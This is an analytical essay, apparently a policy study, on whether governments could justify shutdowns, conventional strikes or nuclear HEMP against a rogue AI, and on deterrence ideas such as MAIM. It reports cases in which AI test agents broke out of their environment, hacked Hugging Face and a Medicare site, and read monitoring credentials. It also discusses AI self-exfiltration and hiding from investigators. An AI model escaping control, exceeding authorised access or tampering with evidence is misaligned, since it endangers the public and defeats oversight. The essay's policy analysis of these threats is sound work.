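A less disruptive shutdown may be possible. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres should restart in a "safe mode" that permits checks but not normal operation. If only copies on large amounts of hardware are dangerous, a government could restore water, hospitals and homes first and keep the large AI sites switched off until the search ended, since people can live for years without those sites. The plan fails if a copy on a few rented chips can do serious harm, or if another country switches its own data centres back on.

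### The dilemma

Nuclear weapons are hard to justify as a last resort because officials can't aim them without knowing where the AI is running, and if they know that, they can usually stop it with less force. They can switch off the servers or cut the power, or bomb the building with conventional weapons if nobody can get in. A nuclear weapon would kill many more people.

The formula for when force makes sense gives the same result. The chance that force would prevent the catastrophe, *q*, is roughly the product of two others:

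*q* = *k* × *d*

Here *k* is the chance that officials know every site that matters, and *d* is the chance that the chosen method disables those sites. A more powerful weapon can raise *d* but not *k*. When *k* is high, *d* is usually high even without nuclear weapons, although cutting the power may not be enough if sites have backup generators.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) affects machines across a wide area, so officials could use it without knowing where the AI's copies are. But the attack would take a great many bursts, which people would have to survive, and it would probably still miss many shielded servers and unplugged drives. Barnett and colleagues list electromagnetic weapons, partial grid shutdowns and cyber weapons among ideas for dealing with an AI on personal computers, but only as subjects for research.

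The dilemma counts against nuclear weapons much more than against conventional strikes, which still have a role at known sites that friendly forces can't enter.

### Cases that might escape it

An operator who refuses to switch off the servers is the easiest case to deal with. In its own territory, a government can send police, or soldiers if the operator has armed guards. If it cannot get a court order in time, it is unlikely to find it easier to get permission for an air strike on one of its own cities.

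A site that the AI controls is harder to shut down. The AI might have locked the staff out of the computers and the building, and the site might generate its own power. People with cutting tools could still break in. A conventional strike becomes a serious option if the AI has robots, weapons or human guards, whom it may have paid or persuaded. A nuclear weapon would help only if the defences could stop everything else. But an AI able to acquire defences that good has probably had the time and skill to place copies elsewhere, so destroying the site would be less likely to stop it.

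An attack is most likely to catch the whole AI in one place during Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window, the short period before copies spread. Speed matters more than explosive power in that period. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance each hour of getting a copy out, there is a 73 per cent chance that none has left after three hours, but only an 8 per cent chance after a day. Technicians who can reach the building can disconnect the AI within minutes, probably before a government could approve a missile strike. A strike would be the quickest option only if nobody could reach the servers, the power supply or the network connections, and if weapons and orders were ready in advance.

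The objection about copies is weakest if the AI needs a few large data centres to stay dangerous. Its copies might be stored anywhere, but the hardware that makes it a threat is too big to hide, and taking away that hardware would contain the AI even if officials never found every copy. They would need to know only the sites that could run a dangerous number of copies, so *k* in the formula could be high.

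Nuclear weapons add little even against an AI that has copied itself widely. Power cuts, seizures and ordinary bombs work best against large data centres, and a government that switches them off can use them again later. The difficulty is that an AI that lost one site could move to another, so governments would have to control every site that could host it, including those in countries that refused to help. They would also need a more complete list of sites than Epoch AI's public one, although intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

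This exception may not last either. Qwen3.6-27B did better in Air and colleagues' tests than an earlier model with more than four times as many weights, and it used one chip instead of two. The success rate of Qwen models of the same size rose from zero to 13 per cent in a single generation. According to AISI's report, the best published models are four to eight months behind the best secret ones. If small models keep catching up, an AI that needs a large data centre today may have a successor that does not, and the list of sites that could run such an AI will grow too long for anyone to maintain.

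That leaves the case of an AI at a known site in a hostile state, where officials can't send police or order the local utility to cut the power. They should first ask the host government to do it, since the host has its own reasons to fear a rogue AI. If it refuses, the remaining options are a conventional strike or, for a buried or very well defended site, perhaps a nuclear one. The dilemma's first half partly fails in this case, because officials know where the AI is but can't shut it down themselves. Even if an attack succeeded completely against the AI, the host might retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

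## How other nuclear-armed states might respond

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit having them. The fifth premise of the argument for a military last resort is that none of these states would respond to an attack on an AI with something worse. Whether that is true depends mostly on whose territory the attack affects.

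### Bombing a data centre at home

Other states have little reason to fight a government that bombs a data centre on its own territory with conventional weapons. The attack takes no foreign land and probably kills few foreigners, and an aircraft dropping bombs does not look like a long-range missile launch on warning systems. Foreign companies and governments that rent space in the building would lose services and perhaps data, as customers did after the drone attacks in the Gulf. They would want compensation, which diplomats and insurers could handle.

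The larger risk is that a rival misunderstands what has happened. The rival's satellites would show the country's biggest AI site on fire. Without an explanation, its officials might suspect a coup, a war with a third country, or an accident that the government was hiding. They might put their forces on alert, and the government that ordered the strike would notice this in the middle of its crisis. One of that government's own officers, unaware of the order, could also blame the explosion on foreign sabotage.

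A prompt public statement would remove most of these dangers. It would also reveal that a dangerous AI had existed and might have copies abroad, which some governments would rather keep secret. Other states would probably find out anyway, and an early warning would let them search their own networks.

The premise therefore holds well for a strike at home, where *R* in the formula for when force makes sense (the expected harm from other states' reactions) is close to zero. *R* should also be low for a conventional strike in an allied country whose government has agreed to it. But these are also the places where police or soldiers can usually stop the AI without a strike.

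### What other countries would see during a HEMP attack

The effects of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) cross borders. A burst 75 km up has a direct line of sight to the ground for almost 1,000 km in every direction. Over central Europe, a circle of that size would include parts of France, Britain and Russia (Kaliningrad, on the Baltic coast), all of which have nuclear weapons. The field would be weak near the edge, but no government could be sure in advance how its equipment would be affected.

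Other countries would detect the missiles before the electromagnetic pulse affected them. The United States and Russia have satellites with infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after liftoff, and ground radars that track the missile once it rises above their horizon. China has been building a similar system. Computers use the missile's path to estimate where it came from and roughly where it will come down. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. Leaders who fear that the attack will destroy their own missiles on the ground would have only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

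Warning systems can't show a warhead's purpose. A warhead meant to explode 75 km up follows much the same path as one meant for a city or a missile silo until the last minute or so of its flight. American land-based missiles heading for East Asia would also generally fly over Russia, so Russia would see them coming towards it even if the AI were not there.

The first explosion would probably not reassure anyone either. Military planners have long expected that a nuclear war might open with high-altitude bursts to disable radars and communications before the main attack arrived. A government that lost contact with some of its radars and then saw more missiles rising would have good reason to think such an attack had begun. An attack on a widely copied AI would require many bursts with gaps between them, so that government would have to decide repeatedly how to respond.

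A false alarm in September 1983 suggests how bad this could be. Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report wrong, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. The 50 to 150 launches in Vermeer's examples would be real, and an officer who saw them could not dismiss them as too few for an attack.

The fourth assumption Vermeer examines is that other nuclear-armed states would be unlikely to respond with a massive nuclear attack. He points out that the United States would be using its nuclear arsenal to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Without communication among many governments and a credible signal of intent, he writes, this would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He thinks it would invite a nuclear response from adversaries, and possibly from partners.

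Under the formula, a HEMP attack that kills 300 million people to prevent extinction passes the test without retaliation when *p* × *q* (the chance of the catastrophe times the chance that the attack would prevent it) is above 3.75 per cent. If retaliation would start a nuclear war that kills four billion, every ten percentage points of risk of that war add five points to the threshold. The threshold is 13.75 per cent at a 20 per cent risk of war and 28.75 per cent at a 50 per cent risk.

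Those figures could still justify the attack if extinction is nearly certain and the pulse is likely to work, which is doubtful. A nuclear war would also leave fewer people and working computers to deal with whatever remained of the AI.

### What advance notice could do

Telling other governments beforehand is the obvious remedy, but it has failed before. On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket resembled an American submarine-launched missile, possibly one sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his aides switched on the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket posed no threat to Russia.

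Advance notice of missile launches still works well enough in ordinary times. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give each other at least 24 hours' warning before launching any long-range ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. A government planning a HEMP attack could do something similar on a larger scale by announcing the number, timing and paths of its missiles, sharing its evidence about the AI, and keeping the rest of its nuclear forces visibly at rest. Any missile that departed from the plan would then stand out.

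A government planning a real first strike would also have good reason to tell its rival that the target was an AI, since a rival who believed this would hold fire. The first nuclear explosions might also disable the radars and communications the rival needed to check that the attacker was keeping to its announced plan. A day's notice may not give foreign experts enough time to examine the evidence, and it may still let the AI learn of the strike and move. An AI able to forge official messages could even send false notices.

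Advance notice can help prevent a rival from retaliating by mistake, but it does much less to prevent deliberate retaliation. Even a rival that fully believes the notice still learns that a foreign government is about to black out its cities and that tens of millions of its people may die. It might sincerely threaten to treat the first burst as an act of war.

Joint action could deal with both problems. The nuclear-armed states could all approve the plan, or each could set off the bursts over its own territory. Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and probably not enough. Yet he considered HEMP mainly because a government could use it quickly and alone. Governments that trusted one another enough to plan nuclear explosions together could probably agree to switch off the electricity instead and turn it back on afterwards.

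### The US–China channel for AI incidents

China and the United States have begun a small part of the communication such a crisis would require. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation.

In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported, based on the White House's account,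 that the dialogue was to meet by November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. This work could matter more than the AI channel if one side detects the other's missiles in flight.

Speaking in New York on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still creating the channel, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Each country would use this direct line to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) adds that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue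 was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so the claim deserves caution.

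Relations could easily worsen before the channel has been shown to work. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A hotline for reporting one's own incidents would help a government explain that it had just bombed its own data centre. It could also carry a warning that an AI had escaped and might be running on Chinese or American servers. It would do much less to make a HEMP attack acceptable, because sending an explanation faster doesn't make it more believable. It also connects only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, excluding Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals.

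### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

When one nuclear-armed state bombs a data centre in another, the target has less to misunderstand, since it can see what has been hit and can probably work out who did it. Some strategists nevertheless think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. The best-known version of this argument came in 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

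The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance faces sabotage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* presents MAIM partly as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), and so will use force to prevent it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this fear is reasonable because a rival that keeps control of the AI may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI endangers everyone.

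Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of responses. A state starts with espionage, to learn how far the rival's project has advanced. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for example through insiders or hackers, and move on to open cyberattacks if that fails. The next step is physical strikes on data centres. The last is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. They believe that rivals can already sabotage an AI project fairly easily, and that MAIM therefore describes the existing situation between the leading AI powers.

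To keep that situation stable, they advise states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Inspections could help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI. None of this depends on a treaty, whereas the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposes would enforce an international ban.

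MAIM would work best if the leading state slowed down or accepted limits, so that no rival had to carry out the threat. For that to happen, a rival must believe that superintelligence is coming and that it would lose badly if the leading state got there first. The rival must also be willing to attack a nuclear-armed state, and that state must give way instead of hitting back. A government that doubts the technology will see no reason to attack, and one that fears nuclear war may be unwilling to. The leading state's response is the most dangerous step, because a state that thinks it is close to a decisive advantage may prefer to defend it.

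### What Jacob Stokes proposed

*Superpowers and AGI*, a more recent report by former White House official Jacob Stokes, brought the upper part of the ladder into public debate. CNAS published it on 27 August 2026. It is about competition between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks.

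Some press coverage made the report sound like a call for war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes the idea in its headline to Stokes and says he treats AGI as inevitable. But in the summary CNAS published with the report, Stokes makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive. He assumes it is imminent or already exists, and then asks what the two governments might do.

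The passages TechRadar quotes from the report are also milder than the headline. Stokes considers what a state could do if its rival were ahead, beginning with sabotage by infiltrators or hackers. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His "final option" is to attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

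In the summary, Stokes asks the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The summary's recommendations do not include bombing China. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because its government would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. On that view, a preventive strike could start a war over an advantage that China would never have gained.

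At an online event a week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier officials had studied nuclear weapons and worked "backwards from the science to the policy implications". Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treated the phrase as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. It described talk of using force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, also warned that a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers.

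Stokes recommended an exercise, and within days an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper presented his report as a sign that Washington had begun to fantasise about using force. The editorial is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to a real attack, but it suggests that such plans may be hard to discuss calmly in public.

### Why AI may be harder to deter than a nuclear attack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. They think a race for superintelligence could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because states would be much less clear about the rules.

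In the Cold War, the act that would bring retaliation was a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. AI improves through many training runs and small changes, and it is hard to say which of them crosses a line. Stokes similarly warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reply that this is why states should explain their escalation ladders in advance and agree on what counts as a destabilising project. That would help, but rivals would have a motive to draw the line just ahead of the other side's current progress.

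Even a clear line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. A data centre that trains a dangerous system may look the same from outside as one that serves a chatbot. Supporters of MAIM answer that rivals can find out by spying. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, which makes them easier to spy on. This is a reasonable reply for now, but it makes stability depend on poor security. A company that properly protected its model weights from thieves would also make its government's rivals more nervous.

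Timing may be the most serious problem. Mutual assured destruction discouraged first strikes because each side expected devastating retaliation regardless. Under MAIM, a state has to attack before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards may be too late. Lawfare reports a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A government that believed him would have a strong reason to strike while its own weapons still worked. The Lawfare article questions this claim and suggests that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant.

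Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can argue that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder give a worried government something to try before it uses missiles. A cyberattack that delays a project by some months also gives governments time to negotiate. But the target would also use those months to improve its security, move its work and perhaps prepare to retaliate. If each round of sabotage works less well than the last, the pressure to escalate grows.

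Critics argue that a state could protect its chips from a strike by spreading them over many sites, hiding some of them or putting them underground. AI Frontiers replies that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. That makes the largest training projects vulnerable for now, but a strike after the weights had been copied elsewhere would anger the rival without removing the AI.

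MAIM could also make a genuine emergency harder to handle. Suppose American officials are convinced that an AI in a Chinese data centre has escaped its operators' control, and they ask Beijing to shut it down. If both countries have spent years threatening to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, Beijing may see the request as a pretext for destroying a successful competitor, and might refuse to let anyone inspect the site. Each government would therefore need a way to show that its concern was about this particular AI, which would be easier if it had not already threatened the same data centre for other reasons.

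### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different answer to the fear that drives MAIM. They want the United States to prepare to survive a period in which an adversary has better AI, so that it does not have to do whatever it takes to prevent one. They take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines are a familiar example. An enemy could not expect to destroy them all in a surprise attack, so their owner could wait out an alarm and was under less pressure to fire first.

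Applied to AI, the strategy would mainly have the United States make its own AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military capabilities that an adversary's AI might provide. Frelinger and Mueller offer it as a way to avoid a strategic disaster whichever course the race to AGI takes, not as a way to win the race or slow it down.

The idea would reduce the incentive to strike early, because a government that expects to remain safe for years after a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb a data centre on uncertain evidence. But nobody knows whether a government could stay safe against a much more capable AI. If Aschenbrenner is right about drones, the submarines may not be safe either.

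It is also hard to reconcile with a military last resort. Preparing for an adversary's new weapons may not prepare a country for an AI that no government controls. And if making the AI industry more resilient means adding backup power and keeping more copies of important systems in different places, the owners' own government will also find the industry harder to shut down. Planners could reduce the conflict by strongly protecting sites against outsiders while keeping a physical shutdown under human control inside, as Gruetzemacher suggests for power systems.

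### What the treaties say

The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto this. A state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. For example, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor.

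A strike on a rival's unfinished AI project would face the same objection. The legal case would be stronger if an AI were already attacking other countries from a site whose government refused to act, though lawyers would argue about whether a system that nobody controls can commit an armed attack. Neither situation would easily justify a HEMP that also damaged uninvolved countries. The ban on threats is also a problem for MAIM, because a threat to bomb a data centre may be unlawful even if nobody carries it out.

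The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Read literally, this includes a HEMP detonation. The United States has long held that the treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, so a government might commit the clearest breach by setting off a HEMP over its own territory to stop a domestic AI when no war is under way. A member can withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it has to give three months' notice. China, France and North Korea never joined.

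The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space. On the usual reading, a missile that only passes through space does neither. The treaty would therefore rule out HEMP weapons kept in orbit for an emergency, but not ones launched from the ground. The explosions might not count as being in space, since they would occur below 100 km and the treaty does not define where space begins. The treaty also requires states to conduct their activities in space with due regard for the interests of other states, which would be hard to reconcile with wrecking their satellites.

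A government convinced that extinction was days away would probably break any of these treaties. Its rivals might not share that conviction, and they would find it easier to treat an attack with no legal basis as an act of war.

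## Deciding to strike: warning, proof and authority

The sixth premise of the argument for a military last resort is that officials could know enough, soon enough, to act. They would have to be convinced that an AI is about to cause a catastrophe before they could convince rival governments. They would need to establish that the cause of the trouble is an AI rather than a foreign state or a software fault, and find out where the AI is running and whether its operators can still stop it. Someone with the legal power to order an attack would then have to do so before the AI acted.

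### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The closest thing to a rehearsal is a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14, and played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis.

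In the first half, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

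In the first half, the players' plans depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they thought they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so one that guessed wrong could lose both the time and the partner it needed most.

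The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said they would act more aggressively if they were uncertain about further attacks. That is worrying because officials are most uncertain at the start, when they are also most likely to attack the wrong target.

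Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in all four runs wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

Much of what the players asked for would have had to exist before the crisis. They wanted backups for food, finance and health systems, a way to shut down particular machines instead of all of them, and a back channel to Beijing. They also wanted experts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI. Many players noted that most such experts work for private companies, so a government might have to rely on the company whose model was under suspicion. In one run, players said the AI would probably have compromised the communications networks they needed to organise a response.

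The exercise is better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of the 12 in the third run were analysts. People who join an exercise about advanced AI also have a reason to suspect an AI from the start, which real officials might not have. Nobody played China, although its reaction matters a great deal to the decision. The players also never had to solve the hardest problem, working out who was responsible, because the organisers told them after a week of game time.

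### How long it took to identify the culprit in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The software developer Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control of several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours.

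Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted the company about the attack that day, without knowing its own part in it. On 19 July OpenAI traced an intrusion into its internal systems to its own tests and began cancelling the affected logins. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel logins that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

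Identifying the culprit therefore took nine days from the start of the attack, under favourable conditions. OpenAI ran the agents, held records of what they had done and had the victim's cooperation. A government investigating an unknown AI might have none of these advantages.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. An AI that wanted to hide might use such credentials to interfere with the evidence against it.

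Independent confirmation took longer still. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended.

The delay was much longer in Australia, where another OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

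| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website's server | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
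| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The mailbox often received hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, which helps explain why the agency first checked the claim.

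A direct line between AI companies and governments could reduce the last 38 days to a few hours. It would not shorten the first 54, when the people responsible for the agent did not know that anything had happened. Even nine days would be too long to catch an AI before it spread. In the earlier example, where an AI has a one-in-ten chance each hour of getting a copy out, at least one copy would almost certainly have left within nine days.

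Neither incident came close to justifying force. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability, according to Fortune (2026), and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agent in Australia was researching spending on medicines. It read aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI could stop its agents by ordinary means, so neither case was a loss of control in the narrow sense. Australia's government set up a taskforce and considered referring the matter to the police.

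The two cases probably overstate how long a warning would go unread and understate how long the AI would go undetected. Nobody would leave a report of an imminent catastrophe unread for a day and a half, at least if it went to the right person. But an AI that meant to escape would try harder to avoid notice than one looking up medical spending.

### False alarms

Governments that accept weaker evidence can act sooner, but they will also act on more false alarms. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg, which was helping to defend ships in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles, mistook two returning American jets for missiles and shot one down. Months of real missile attacks had made the mistake easier to believe. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a radio call saying, "Stop shooting at us." According to the Navy's investigation, the battle watch captain gave no order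 to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

Nuclear warning systems have produced worse errors. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers, which displayed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays show a missile attack again. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

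A false alarm about an AI would be harder to disprove than one about missiles, which is exposed within about half an hour when nothing lands. If an AI is hiding, there may be no visible difference from a world without it. Much of the evidence would be computer records, which a capable AI might alter. A hostile government could also forge them to provoke an attack on someone else's data centre.

The problem is worse because real catastrophes are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 100,000 serious AI incidents is the beginning of a catastrophe, and that a monitoring system detects every real one but also raises the alarm in one in every 1,000 harmless incidents. The system would give about 100 false alarms for each true one, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being right.

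A second check of the same quality would raise that chance to about 91 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first system's. Two agencies that read the same falsified log have in effect done only one check. Independent evidence would have to come from other sources, such as a building's electricity use, records from other companies' networks, or people who can go inside and look.

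### When the military's own tools use AI

The officials weighing this evidence would probably get some of it from AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes how that might go wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a large language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept it by force. Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction.

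The story comes from a single CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Other outlets repeat it without confirming it independently. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*, and the Pentagon has not confirmed the account. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

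Biddle's version matches the others on the main facts. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* explains that the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

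The claim about extinction goes well beyond this evidence. The phrase "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source. *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, an article in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, points out that there is too little public information to say whether the operation would have led to a clash with China. Even if it had, the clash would have caused extinction only if it became a nuclear war that killed everyone.

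Even in the more modest version, the people who planned the operation treated the document as ordinary intelligence, and its standard format gave them no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. A report that a rogue AI was running in a particular foreign data centre could reach a president in the same way. Someone caught the mistake about the ship by checking the original information, but an official with only minutes to act might skip that step.

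The US military uses these tools widely. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking what such tools produce, and a former senior official said the internal ones are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If a commercial model went rogue, analysts might end up investigating it with another copy of the same model. Planners would need to know beforehand which tools depend on which models, and how to work without them.

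People make serious errors without AI too. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the target and that the military's systems did not share information properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Supporters of AI in targeting hope it will catch mistakes like this one. It might if someone checks its conclusions against the original evidence, but a faster system leaves less time to check.

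The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting that February of more than 60 specialists, who thought the danger of using AI in nuclear work varied greatly with the task. AI that helps with research on nuclear weapons may be less risky, while AI that helps leaders decide whether to use them could be extremely dangerous. AI that combines data from early-warning sensors could contribute to an accidental war, but better analysis of intelligence could help prevent one.

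One panellist defended slow decisions because delay gives diplomats and others time to calm a crisis. Delay is sensible when the danger is a nuclear rival, but it could be fatal when an AI is about to copy itself. A HEMP attack on an AI would involve both dangers.

### Who could order an attack

Colgan and colleagues found that American officials have no quick legal way to cut off a data centre's electricity. The President has wider powers over the armed forces, but the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the President use troops against rebellions and against violence or conspiracies that prevent the government from enforcing the law. Congress wrote the Act with human rebels in mind. It would probably apply if armed guards were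 keeping police out of a data centre, but it is unclear whether software alone could count as an insurrection.

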